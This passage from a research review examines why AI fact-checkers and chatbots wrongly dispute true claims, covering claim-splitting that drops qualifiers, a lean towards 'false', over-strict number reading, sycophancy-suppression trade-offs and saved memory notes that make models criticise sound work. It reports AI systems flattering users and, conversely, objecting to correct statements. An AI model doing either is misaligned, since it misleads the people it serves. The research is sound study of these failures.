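| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore is a widely used method that breaks text into the smallest facts it can. AlignScore, the weakest checker, improved a little because it had simpler statements to judge. The stronger checkers could already handle most whole claims, so they had less to gain and were hurt more by the errors that splitting introduced. VeriScore, which produces fewer parts, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy slightly, to 67.3%.

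Hu and colleagues examined claims that a checker judged correctly when whole but wrongly once split. The splitting errors they describe include missing details, lost comparisons or causes, vague references, needless repetition and changes of meaning. The Bangladesh split would count as a lost comparison and a change of meaning. When they had a model look for such errors in the FActScore split and revise it, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, just above its score on whole answers.

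*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) explains why the problem is hard to avoid. Splitting isolates a single fact, but restoring context adds words so that the fact makes sense by itself. If a system restores all the context, each part ends up close to the original claim, and the checker can't tell which fact to judge. *DnDScore* therefore gives the checker both the short statement to judge and a longer one as context.

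One test used biographies written by 12 language models, with Wikipedia as the reference. Judging each short statement with its context, rather than alone, changed 17% of the verdicts, nearly all from false to true. This could mean checkers often reject true statements when the context is missing.

However, most of the missing context may have been names rather than qualifiers. In a similar comparison, about half of the changes from false to true involved replacing a pronoun, as when "She" became "Susan Sarandon". In another case, the added words showed which Prince Daniel the biography was about. The figures also count every changed verdict, whether or not the new verdict was correct. So they are consistent with lost qualifiers causing false corrections, but they aren't good evidence of it.

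Other studies of splitting disagree about whether it helps at all:

- *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in GPT-4's performance, and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost.
- On claims containing numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a large overall gain, although splitting too finely led to some wrong verdicts.
- *Think Right, Not More* (2025), also on numerical claims, found that splitting them into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

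*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Splitting a claim helped when each part came with its own evidence, but made no difference or did harm when the system reused the evidence for the whole claim. Matching the evidence to each part wouldn't fix the Bangladesh example, though, because the best evidence on "Bangladesh was the most densely populated country" is a ranking that refutes it.

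### Rigid splitting and a partial repair

In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested an especially rigid way of splitting claims, which sorts each one into up to six slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. They wanted to show which evidence supports which part of a claim, because models often reach the right verdict while citing text that doesn't establish it. They call the cited text a warrant, and use "warrant gap" for the difference between reaching the right verdict and citing adequate evidence for it.

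Their repair, SIFT, adds a second look at the whole claim. It works as follows:

1. The model decides which of the six slots the claim uses.
2. For each slot and each piece of evidence, it copies out any words that support or contradict that part of the claim.
3. The system combines these results into a first verdict. It chooses "supports" if the copied words cover the slots in use and no contradiction outweighs them.
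4. The model goes back to the evidence with the whole claim and looks for a passage that explicitly supports or contradicts all of it.
5. The system confirms that the passage really appears in the evidence. A supporting passage changes any other verdict to "supports", and a contradicting passage changes "supports" to "refutes". Otherwise the first verdict stands.

The rigid method stops after the third step. The table compares both methods with direct prompting, in which the model judges the whole claim at once. The last column shows a more flexible split into as many separate facts as the claim contains. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

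| Dataset | Model | Direct | Rigid slots | SIFT | Flexible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| FEVER | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 88.1 |
| FEVER | Gemma 2 9B | 88.7 | 61.1 | 78.7 | 93.3 |
| SciFact | Qwen3-4B | 69.7 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| SciFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 73.4 |
| SciFact | Gemma 2 9B | 76.1 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
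| 5PILS | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 5PILS | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| 5PILS | Gemma 2 9B | 74.8 | 66.2 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| DP | Qwen3-4B | 57.9 | 41.5 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| DP | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 60.0 |
| DP | Gemma 2 9B | 61.9 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 64.2 |

Rigid slots lowered Gemma's accuracy on FEVER by 27.6 percentage points, the largest drop in the experiment. They lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 rows, and SIFT recovered 53.2% of the loss across those 10. It recovered about three-quarters of the loss for Qwen but only about a fifth for Llama. SIFT was still less accurate than direct prompting in eight rows, including all four for Llama.

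Dey and Collomosse point out that under direct prompting, models often cited poor evidence for their correct verdicts. They measured this by having a separate language model check whether the cited text entailed the claim. On DP, only 29.7% of Llama's "supports" verdicts passed under direct prompting, compared with 68.1% under SIFT. Better citations help someone auditing the system, but a person who has made a true claim is still better off with a correct verdict and a weak citation than with a false correction.

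These losses don't show how often splitting leads to false corrections, because the accuracy figures combine "refutes" and "not enough information" into one answer. Some of SIFT's errors were clearly in the other direction, since 486 of the 2,036 claims it labelled "supports" on FEVER and SciFact were not supported. With direct prompting, about 200 of 1,667 such labels were wrong, although that count excludes some of Llama's verdicts.

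The algorithm's six slots also leave no obvious place for a qualifier like "among those with over 50 million people", so its first verdict on the Bangladesh claim might well be "refutes". If the evidence is a ranking of all countries by density, the second look won't find a passage that explicitly supports the whole claim. The verdict then stays "refutes", because the fifth step can change it only to "supports", not to "not enough information".

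Another stage compares the whole claim with short stretches of the evidence and can override SIFT when the match is very strong or very weak. In a test on held-out claims, this raised accuracy in nine of 12 comparisons with SIFT, though only three of the gains were statistically significant. It was still less accurate than direct prompting in four comparisons. It can't help if the earlier stages picked out the wrong person or fact.

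The flexible split did better than SIFT in eight of the 12 rows, and its worst loss against direct prompting was 7.4 points. Its instructions required every qualifier in the claim to appear in at least one of the parts. This may have helped, but most FEVER claims contain only about one fact, so the method hardly had to split them. The rule also isn't strict enough to exclude the faulty Bangladesh split, which includes "over 50 million people" in one part but not in the part that needs it.

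### Checking each part for the qualifiers it needs

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) split sentences into parts and check each part individually. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to do the splitting, first on examples from a much larger model and then by rewarding good splits. Before splitting a sentence, the model has to identify relationships such as comparisons, conditions and group membership, so that it can preserve them.

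During training, a separate model graded every part against a checklist. One question was whether the part included every qualifier it needed to be accurate, such as a time, place, condition or scope. "Bangladesh was the most densely populated country" should fail on this question.

In one of the published splits, the model correctly kept a qualifier with its claim. In the original sentence, the footballer Ronaldo is, at 17, the youngest member of the Brazilian squad that won the 1994 World Cup. The model put his age in one part and kept "the youngest member of the Brazilian squad that won the 1994 FIFA World Cup" together in the other. Separating "youngest" from the squad would have changed the group he was compared with.

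In another example, a bad split caused a system to reject a true claim. The original sentence gives Harrison Ford's parents as Dorothy, a former radio actress, and John William "Christopher" Ford, an advertising executive. VeriScore turned this into the claim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy, and the checker rejected it. The new method identified the parents correctly, and the checker accepted its version. VeriScore's error was confusing the parents rather than dropping a qualifier, but the system still disputed something the original sentence didn't claim.

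The training penalty for a missing qualifier is small. The qualifier question makes up 15% of the checklist score, so a part that fails only this question still scores 0.85 out of 1. If a claim has two parts and the other is perfect, the checklist score is their geometric mean, about 0.92. The checklist is one of three equally weighted rewards. The other two are for correct formatting and for splits that lead the checker to the right verdict, so a lost qualifier reduces the total reward more when it changes the verdict.

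The trained model's splits led to an average macro-F1 score (the F1 score averaged over the two verdicts) of 71.75 out of 100 across six test settings, compared with 69.17 for the same model without training and 65.51 for FActScore's method. VeriScore or simple prompting did better than the trained model on the two datasets with the longest answers. Training without the checklist lowered the score from 73.15 to 71.70 on one dataset and from 67.23 to 66.10 on another. Magomere and colleagues removed the whole checklist, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, came from the qualifier question.

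## Ruling out other reasons for rejecting a true claim

A model that receives a true claim with every qualifier intact and wrongly disputes it hasn't necessarily missed a qualifier. Models also reject true claims for at least four other reasons, and a test that can't distinguish these from missed qualifiers will overestimate how often models miss them.

| Cause | Typical objection to a true claim | How to check |
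|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | A true fact about something the claim doesn't cover, such as Mawson Peak | The model accepts claims that would be true even without the qualifier, such as "Everest is the highest mountain in Asia" |
| Lean towards "false" | Almost anything | The model also rejects the Everest claim, or rejects both a statement and its opposite |
| Missing evidence treated as contrary evidence | The source doesn't mention this | The model accepts the claim when a source states it directly |
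| Strict reading of a number or hedge | The real figure is slightly different | The model accepts the claim when the figure is exact |
| Outdated or missing knowledge | An old or mistaken fact about the right subject | The model accepts the claim when it has a current source |

The checks count for more than the objections, because a model can produce a reason to fit almost any verdict.

### A general lean towards "false"

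Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, turned yes-or-no questions into pairs of statements, one true and one false. One question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT rejected the statement that the answer is "no", because people could still use quartz in various ways. It also rejected the correct statement, that the answer is "yes", because quartz doesn't sustain human life. In the second case ChatGPT replaced "useful" with a much stronger requirement, so a tendency to judge statements false can occur together with a misreading of the claim.

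Both statements in a pair require the same knowledge, so ignorance alone should cause about as many errors on the true statements as on the false ones. But all three models the team tested made more errors on the true ones.

Catalán Gris and Gerdes (2026), in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, found a similar imbalance in a much newer model, GPT-5.2. They paired each of 235 statements from journal articles on syntax with a false counterpart. For example, one true statement is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an "absolutive" subject. The false version replaces "absolutive" with "ergative", another grammatical case.

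| Model and test | True statements rejected | False statements accepted | Share of all answers that were "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, general questions | 57% | 27% | 65% |
| ChatGPT, general questions | 47% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-4, general questions | 26% | 18% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, linguistics, one statement at a time | 48% | 8% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2, linguistics, lists of ten | 31% | 19% | 56% |

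The last column follows from the other two. Half the statements were false, so a model that favored neither answer would answer "false" about half the time. The figures for general questions leave out cases where a model answered "unknown".

Putting the linguistic statements in lists made GPT-5.2 accept more of the true ones, but also more of the false ones. Its accuracy rose only from 72% to 75%, so the new format mostly changed how readily it answered "true". This supports the researchers' view that the 48% is due more to caution than to ignorance.

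GPT-5.2 had to answer "true" or "false", so some of its rejections may have meant "I can't confirm that". When Catalán Gris and Gerdes kept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.75, accuracy rose to 83%. Linguists also often write "usually", "some" or "may", and the published results don't separate statements with such words from the rest. GPT-5.2 may have rejected some statements because it missed these words, but the experiment can't show how many.

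Song and colleagues also found that the models were generally more confident when they wrongly answered "false" than when they wrongly answered "true". GPT-4 made fewer errors than Mistral but was more overconfident in the ones it made.

The team then had each model paraphrase the passage and the question before judging the statement. This helped ChatGPT, which rejected 38% of true statements instead of 47% and accepted about as many false ones as before. Mistral also rejected fewer true statements, but it answered "unknown" far more often, and its rejection rate among the true statements it did judge rose from 57% to 59%.

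GPT-4 got worse, rejecting 45% of true statements instead of 26%. The researchers noticed that it often extracted no facts from the passage, or replied that there was no information related to the question. All three models date from 2023, so we can infer little about current models from these rates.

Safety training or training against sycophancy might contribute to the lean toward rejecting claims. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that models refused to write supporting text for potentially harmful claims but readily wrote refutations. A system that gathers evidence this way could end up with more material against such claims than for them. The effect on verdicts may be small, though. In the same experiments, slanted prompts greatly changed which documents the system retrieved but moved the final verdicts by at most four percentage points.

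### Models that did better on true claims

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, found the opposite pattern. They had models write news stories from prompts that contained deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They then picked out the checkable claims by hand. GPT-4o judged 697 claims from its own stories, of which 165 were true and 532 were false.

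| Claims and setting | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, no search | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| False claims, no search | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| True claims, with search results | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| False claims, with search results | 72% | 13% | 16% |

Without search, GPT-4o did better on true claims mainly because it gave no verdict on more than half of the false ones. This conflicts less with the results from the paired statements than it seems to, because GPT-4o could decline to answer and the true and false claims weren't matched for difficulty. The researchers suggest that true claims are easier because training data is more likely to contain them.

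Search results removed the advantage and led GPT-4o to wrongly reject 24 of the true claims instead of four, although they also helped it catch far more of the false ones. Across true and false claims, the researchers traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. Some irrelevant results could have been true facts about a different case, like Mawson Peak, but the researchers don't report how many were.

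A much larger comparison can't settle whether models lean towards "false". In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. All five were less accurate on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-4o was 65% accurate on claims worded as facts and 79% accurate on those worded as opinions, excluding the 43% of all claims on which it gave no verdict.

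The researchers suspect that models rely on tone and plausibility instead of checking facts. But more of the opinions may also have been false, and a model that tends to answer "false" would then score well on them. The published accuracy figures don't separate true claims from false ones, so they can't show whether either explanation is correct.

### Missing evidence treated as contrary evidence

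A model can also reject a claim because its search found nothing. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, searches returned no results for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them. The prompt introduced the search results and then showed an empty list, which the researchers think may have led the model to guess "false". Most of the claims were false, so that guess would usually have been right, but on a true claim it would be a false correction.

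*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) includes a rule against this mistake. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and GPT-4.1 nano checked claims from a sample of them against Wikipedia. Under the rule, the checker may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim.

One example in the prompt is the claim that a school opened in 1920. Evidence that it opened in 1850 refutes the claim. Evidence that mentions only the school's location in Paris and its art programmes is "insufficient".

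They needed the rule because a checker without it tends to treat claims missing from the evidence as refuted by it. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, the checker found 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% impossible to verify. If it had counted the unverifiable claims as refuted, GPT-5-mini would have appeared to get almost a third of its claims wrong.

The instruction didn't always work. The researchers' software also searched the explanation of each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention", and changed the verdict to "insufficient" when it found one. It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

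Missing evidence can refute a claim if the source is complete. For example, a complete list of Nobel laureates in physics that names only Albert Einstein for 1921 shows that Niels Bohr didn't win that year. Most web searches can't be assumed to be complete, so "not enough evidence" was the right label for the Kenyan curfew claim.

The rule requiring an explicit contradiction wouldn't prevent the Kosciuszko error, because a model that has lost "on the mainland" will treat the height of Mawson Peak as one. The reason given for a rejection therefore helps to separate the two causes. A model that has lost a qualifier cites a real fact that doesn't apply, rather than a gap in the evidence. Saeed and Razniewski's results also offer little information about hedges, because they prompted the checker to skip hedged statements when picking out claims.

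### How much the choice of checker matters

People also agreed with GPT-4.1 nano least often when its verdict was "refuted". A human reviewer accepted 82% of its "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and seven of ten based on other websites. Agreement on the other two verdicts was 88% to 94%. Saeed and Razniewski explain that people and the checker often disagree about whether evidence contradicts a claim or merely doesn't mention it.

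Two checkers can also disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that composes answers from Reddit comments. The researchers used two verifiers to test whether the comments cited for each claim supported it. Both found unsupported claims, but they disagreed enough that the researchers don't treat either verifier's rate as a precise estimate.

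Even on chart claims correctly labeled as true in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, rejection rates ranged from about 21% to 47%, depending on the model. A rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the checker and gives its instructions.

This is a particular problem when measuring dropped qualifiers, because if the checker drops the same qualifier as the model it is grading, it will mark a false correction as correct. A second checker helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake, so people need to read at least a sample of the cases where both checkers agree, as well as those where they differ.

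### Strict reading of numbers

A model may interpret a claim's scope correctly and still reject the claim because a figure is slightly off. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) studied this by editing the numbers in real claims from the QuanTemp dataset. Some of the edits keep a true claim true, such as changing "12" to "twelve", "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars", or "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent". The table shows the percentage of true claims that models accepted when the prompt contained no worked examples.

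| Model | Original claim | Number in words | Rounded, with "about" | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 69 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 80 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 72 | 72 | 68 | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 86 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 77 | 75 | 73 |
| o3 | 76 | 77 | 75 | 78 |

Writing the number in words made almost no difference, so the models weren't reacting to just any edit. Rounding the number or replacing it with a range made several of them reject many more true claims. A model that overlooked "about" or "between" would do this, because it would compare the bare numbers with the evidence. In these cases, reading a number too strictly is the same error as dropping a qualifier.

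The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Only 188 of the 260 true claims had a version with a range, and those claims may already have been harder. A model might also have taken the range into account but disputed the claim because the evidence gave an exact figure. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 were hardly affected.

Aarnes and Setty also tried a stricter prompt, which included a warning that the numbers in the evidence might not match the claim and six examples, all with the verdict "false". In one example, Canada's population was about 45 million in the claim and 40.5 million in the evidence. With this prompt, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 87% of the false claims whose numbers were 10% too high and written in words, up from 83%. But it accepted 63% of unedited true claims, down from 72%, and 55% of true claims with ranges, down from 62%.

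One of the false claims was about federal stimulus money per reported COVID-19 case. In the claim, some states were getting more than $330,000 and New York only about $13,200, while the figures in the evidence were $300,000 and $12,000. Gemini called the claim essentially true despite "minor discrepancies" when given the basic prompt, but false when given the stricter one, because $13,200 didn't match $12,000. The researchers count the second verdict as correct, since they had raised both figures by 10% to make the claim false.

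They are right about the figures. Someone who says $13,200 rather than $13,000 implies accuracy to roughly the nearest hundred dollars, and $12,000 is well outside that, even allowing for some leeway from "about". But the speaker's main point was that New York got far less than other states, and the ratio is 25 to 1 with either set of figures. A good reply would correct the amounts and confirm the comparison, which a bare "false" would wrongly cast doubt on.

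How much error to allow depends on how precise the claim is and what the speaker uses the number to show. If 46,000 people attended a march, "about 50,000" is a fair description even though it is almost 9% too high. If a candidate won 49% of the vote, "about 54%" is too high by a similar proportion, but it is misleading because it turns a minority into a majority.

A comparison can show whether a model takes account of the word "about". Given evidence that a town has 12,150 residents, the model should accept "about 12,000" and reject "exactly 12,000". A model that rejects both has probably ignored "about", unless it rejects most claims.

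### Outdated or missing knowledge

An error caused by outdated information can look very much like one caused by ignoring a time qualifier. Croatia adopted the euro in 2023 and Bulgaria in 2026. If someone says in late 2026 that Bulgaria is the newest member of the euro area, a model whose information predates Bulgaria's entry may reply that Croatia is. If someone says that Croatia was the newest member in 2024, and a model objects that Bulgaria joined later, the model has the current information but has ignored the year.

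The four true headlines that ChatGPT called false in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment were errors of the first kind. However, missing knowledge doesn't always lead to a false correction. Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct, soundly reasoned verdict on 80% of claims from local news stories, compared with 39% of claims from national or international ones. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to thinner coverage of local events in training data. But these failures include the many claims on which the model gave no verdict, which is reasonable when it lacks the relevant information.

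The date of a claim doesn't reliably show why a model rejected it, either. Saju and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 73% of the claims from before its training data ended and 80% of the later ones. The model may have learned some newer information in later training, or judged the newer claims by how they sounded.

Giving the model a current source is a better check. If it then accepts that Bulgaria is the newest member, its knowledge was out of date. If it uses the same source to dispute that Croatia was the newest member in 2024, it has overlooked the year in the claim.

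## Measuring unwarranted corrections in conversation

Checks on why a model rejected a true claim usually assume that someone asked the model to judge the claim, but people seldom do that in conversation. Someone planning a holiday might write, "In January we're climbing Kosciuszko, the highest mountain on the Australian mainland. What should we pack?" The person wants a packing list and mentions the claim only in passing. The model can let the claim pass, agree with it, mention the higher peak on Heard Island or tell the person that they are wrong.

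A false correction in chat therefore takes two steps, which a benchmark usually merges. The model has to judge a true claim false, and it has to decide to object:

rate of false corrections = (share of true claims judged false) × (share of those that draw an objection)

An unwarranted correction disputes a true claim or "corrects" an assumption the person never made, for example by telling a holidaymaker that Kosciuszko isn't the highest mountain in the world. These corrections are harder to count than true-or-false verdicts, because "that's a slight oversimplification" is an objection even though it doesn't contain the word "false". A low rate of unwarranted corrections may mean that a model reads carefully, or that it hardly ever objects to anything.

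The experiments on conversation measure how readily models object to what people say, and what makes them object more or less, but none isolates the effect of qualifiers.

### Patients whose questions were sound

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a patient's question takes something false for granted. One of its 585 questions comes from a person whose 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma. The mother's companions have told her that she won't be treated because of the stage, and the person asks what to expect. A good reply would explain that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

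The team had models write questions containing false assumptions, based on a list of 994 common myths about cancer. They kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered without correcting the assumption, and cancer doctors then checked them. GPT-5 did best of the 17 models tested, fully correcting the false assumption in 42.1% of the questions. That figure probably understates how often GPT-5 would correct an ordinary patient's mistake, because the team selected questions that earlier models had failed.

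The researchers also collected 150 questions with no false assumption, which makes their test unusually informative about unwarranted corrections. They then tried two ways of making models more alert. The first used GEPA, which repeatedly revises a prompt in response to its failures. The second added a monitoring agent to MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model play doctors discussing a case.

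| System | False assumptions corrected | Sound questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tuned prompt | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents | 2% | 90% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents with monitoring agent | 81% | 35% |

Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract that such methods raised the correction rate to 80% but also made models wrongly flag false assumptions in 41% of the sound questions. Scores on other medical tests fell by about 10% in relative terms.

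Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many patients are mistaken. If *p* is the share of questions with a false assumption, *c* the share of those that the model corrects, and *f* the share of sound questions that it wrongly corrects, then:

share of corrections that are unwarranted = (1 − p)f ÷ ((1 − p)f + pc)

Suppose one question in ten contains a false assumption. Out of 100 questions, Gemini with its original prompt would make about four good corrections and four unwarranted ones. With the tuned prompt, it would make about nine good ones and 29 unwarranted ones, so roughly three-quarters of its corrections would be mistaken.

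The error rate in real conversations would probably be lower than 41%. The 150 sound questions were unusually easy to misjudge, because models had already flagged them as containing a false assumption before doctors cleared them. The rate still clearly rose, since the models misjudged far fewer of the same questions before the researchers told them to be careful.

Building the benchmark revealed an error close to missing a qualifier, although the benchmark wasn't designed to test qualifiers. Doctors reviewed 888 candidate questions and approved 585. According to the first version of *Cancer-Myth*, from 2025, one of the two main reasons for discarding a question was that the proposed correction ignored what was already happening to the patient. For example, the correction might be that surgery isn't the only option, when the question made clear that the patient was already undergoing surgery.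 That is true of the disease in general but doesn't help this patient. The other reason was that the question lacked context, such as the patient's age, needed to tell whether the correction applied.

At least one question in the published examples seems to have a similar problem. Someone whose brother has melanoma says the family plans regular full-body skin checks for him "to catch any new issues early", and asks how often he should have them. The benchmark's correction is that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or inside the body. That is worth knowing, but the family didn't say skin checks would find every melanoma. A model that said how often to have the checks but didn't mention melanoma elsewhere in the body would lose a point for failing to correct an assumption the family may not have made.

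### Training models to disagree

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the facts, leaves people's mistakes uncorrected, so developers have a good reason to make models object more. But models may then start to object to true statements as well.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested both sides of 25 topics on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In separate conversations, a user said, for example, that cats are better than dogs or that dogs are better than cats, and asked whether the model agreed. A sycophantic model would agree with both. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but mostly rejected the reverse, which suggests that it wasn't simply flattering the user.

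Buchan then used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Buchan recorded these just before the model agreed or disagreed with a user and took the difference between the averages:

steering vector = average activations before disagreeing − average activations before agreeing

Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes makes it more likely to disagree, and scaling the vector up strengthens the effect. At a strength that left the replies coherent, agreement fell by 89% on the topics where Llama had agreed with both sides. Agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% to 20% depending on the analysis.

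The model had become more inclined to say no, and a missed qualifier can't explain those rejections, because "The Earth is round" has none and the model had usually endorsed such statements before. A test that used only the false versions would have found nothing wrong, since Llama already agreed with fewer than 6% of them and that rate could barely fall. The experiment used only six topics of this kind and one small model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

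Retraining a model to resist users' errors can also make it reject their correct suggestions. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. They had a simulated user suggest the right answer, adding "I am not sure", and measured how often the model accepted it. In a separate test, the model had to answer correctly despite an error in the user's message.

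| Method | Mistral 7B: correct despite the user's error | Mistral 7B: accepts the user's right answer | Qwen2.5 7B: correct despite the user's error | Qwen2.5 7B: accepts the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on examples of disagreement | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Training that rewards correct final answers (GRPO) | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
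| Training that also rewards useful reasoning steps (SMART) | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Llama 2, the third model, accepted 35.2% of right answers after training on examples of disagreement. The models that learned to resist users this way accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid input, and still got only about one in five misleading questions right. SMART, the team's own method, did better on both measures, so a model can learn to resist mistaken users without rejecting the ones who are right. It rewards each step of the model's reasoning according to how much that step reduces uncertainty about the correct answer.

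The comparison doesn't include the original models without step-by-step prompting, so it can't show exactly how much the training reduced acceptance. The models had also failed all of these questions on their own, so they may have rejected the right answer because they failed to recognize it, and the bare suggestion gave no reason to accept it.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) did give the models a reason to change wrong answers. If a model first answered correctly, the simulated user pushed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" If it first answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. The note was either described as a reference or began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim. The table shows the averages over four sets of questions, before any training.

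| Model | Abandons a right answer under pressure | Fixes a wrong answer after a reference note | Fixes it after the same note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models gave less weight to the evidence when it came from the user. Some reduction is sensible, because "I think" expresses doubt in a way that a reference note doesn't. But these models also gave way to users who offered no evidence, so they weren't judging users' contributions very well in either case.

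The team then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best, became more likely to give in. The other three resisted better, but each became less likely to accept good evidence on three of the four question sets. The worst case was Llama 3.1 on a fact-checking dataset, where it gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but accepted good evidence 49 to 54 points less often. On questions about little-known people and works, the same training improved both behaviours. Training on examples of both behaviours together reduced the trade-off, but in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two still didn't improve together.

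A model that keeps its wrong answer after a user supplies the right one is contradicting a true statement, which is closer to a false correction than refusing to be flattered is. However, the notes were about facts the models lacked, and all four models are small. The results are evidence that a general reluctance to agree can produce unwarranted corrections in conversation, but they don't measure how often this happens in the leading chatbots.

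### A request for strictness that outlives its occasion

The user can also cause the overshoot. Many assistants now save notes about a person and load them into later conversations. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) tested what happens when an assistant loads a saved request in a situation it wasn't meant for.

In one condition, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. Five Claude models wrote notes about these conversations, and the researchers loaded the notes into new sessions where the user asked for comments on an argument. All 40 arguments in this test were sound. Without notes, the models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of them.

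| Model | Sound arguments criticised as flawed, with notes |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8% |

In one of the notes, a student who had been drilling problems after a bad semester told the model to prefer "rigor over reassurance" and to flag any leap or vague claim. The user later presented a business argument that customers' preferences lie on a spectrum, so the company can serve existing and new customers together instead of treating the matter as a binary choice. Without the note, Opus 4.7 praised the user for rejecting a false dichotomy. With the note, it called the argument a straw man, objecting that the user hadn't shown that anyone had proposed a binary choice.

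A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position. The part of the argument that Liang and colleagues print doesn't mention an opponent, and recommending against a binary choice doesn't imply that somebody recommended one. The model therefore objected to a claim the user hadn't made, as in the Kosciuszko case, but it did so by reading an extra claim into the argument rather than by dropping a phrase.

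A reader might object that the student had asked for harsh criticism, and that a strict critic can find something to say about any argument, however sound. The researchers also relied on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to decide whether each reply asserted a flaw. Their results for mathematics are less open to objection, because human graders had already marked the olympiad proofs and even strict feedback shouldn't find errors in a correct one. With the strict notes, all five models gave significantly too little credit to fully correct proofs. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 marked down a proof that the graders had given seven out of seven. It did so with six of the ten notes, but in none of ten attempts without a note.

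In this experiment, it was the user's request that lost its limits. A student who asks for strict marking of practice problems has asked for strictness only on those problems. About 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, and most presented such requests as standing preferences. The researchers illustrate the general mistake by comparing a memory that records an action with its original context to one that records the action alone. A model that follows the second version faithfully will still misapply it. Requests for kindness also did harm. When given notes from users who had asked for it, Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%.

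Users' complaints about nitpicking chatbots are anecdotal evidence. A genuine post about a chatbot quibbling with a true remark shows that the exchange happened, but not how often such exchanges happen, because people don't post about ordinary replies. Unless the post includes the user's exact words, the model's name, any custom instructions and any notes the assistant had saved about the user, nobody can tell whether the chatbot missed a qualifier or was following a request for bluntness that the user made months earlier and has forgotten.

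### Mistakes that models let pass

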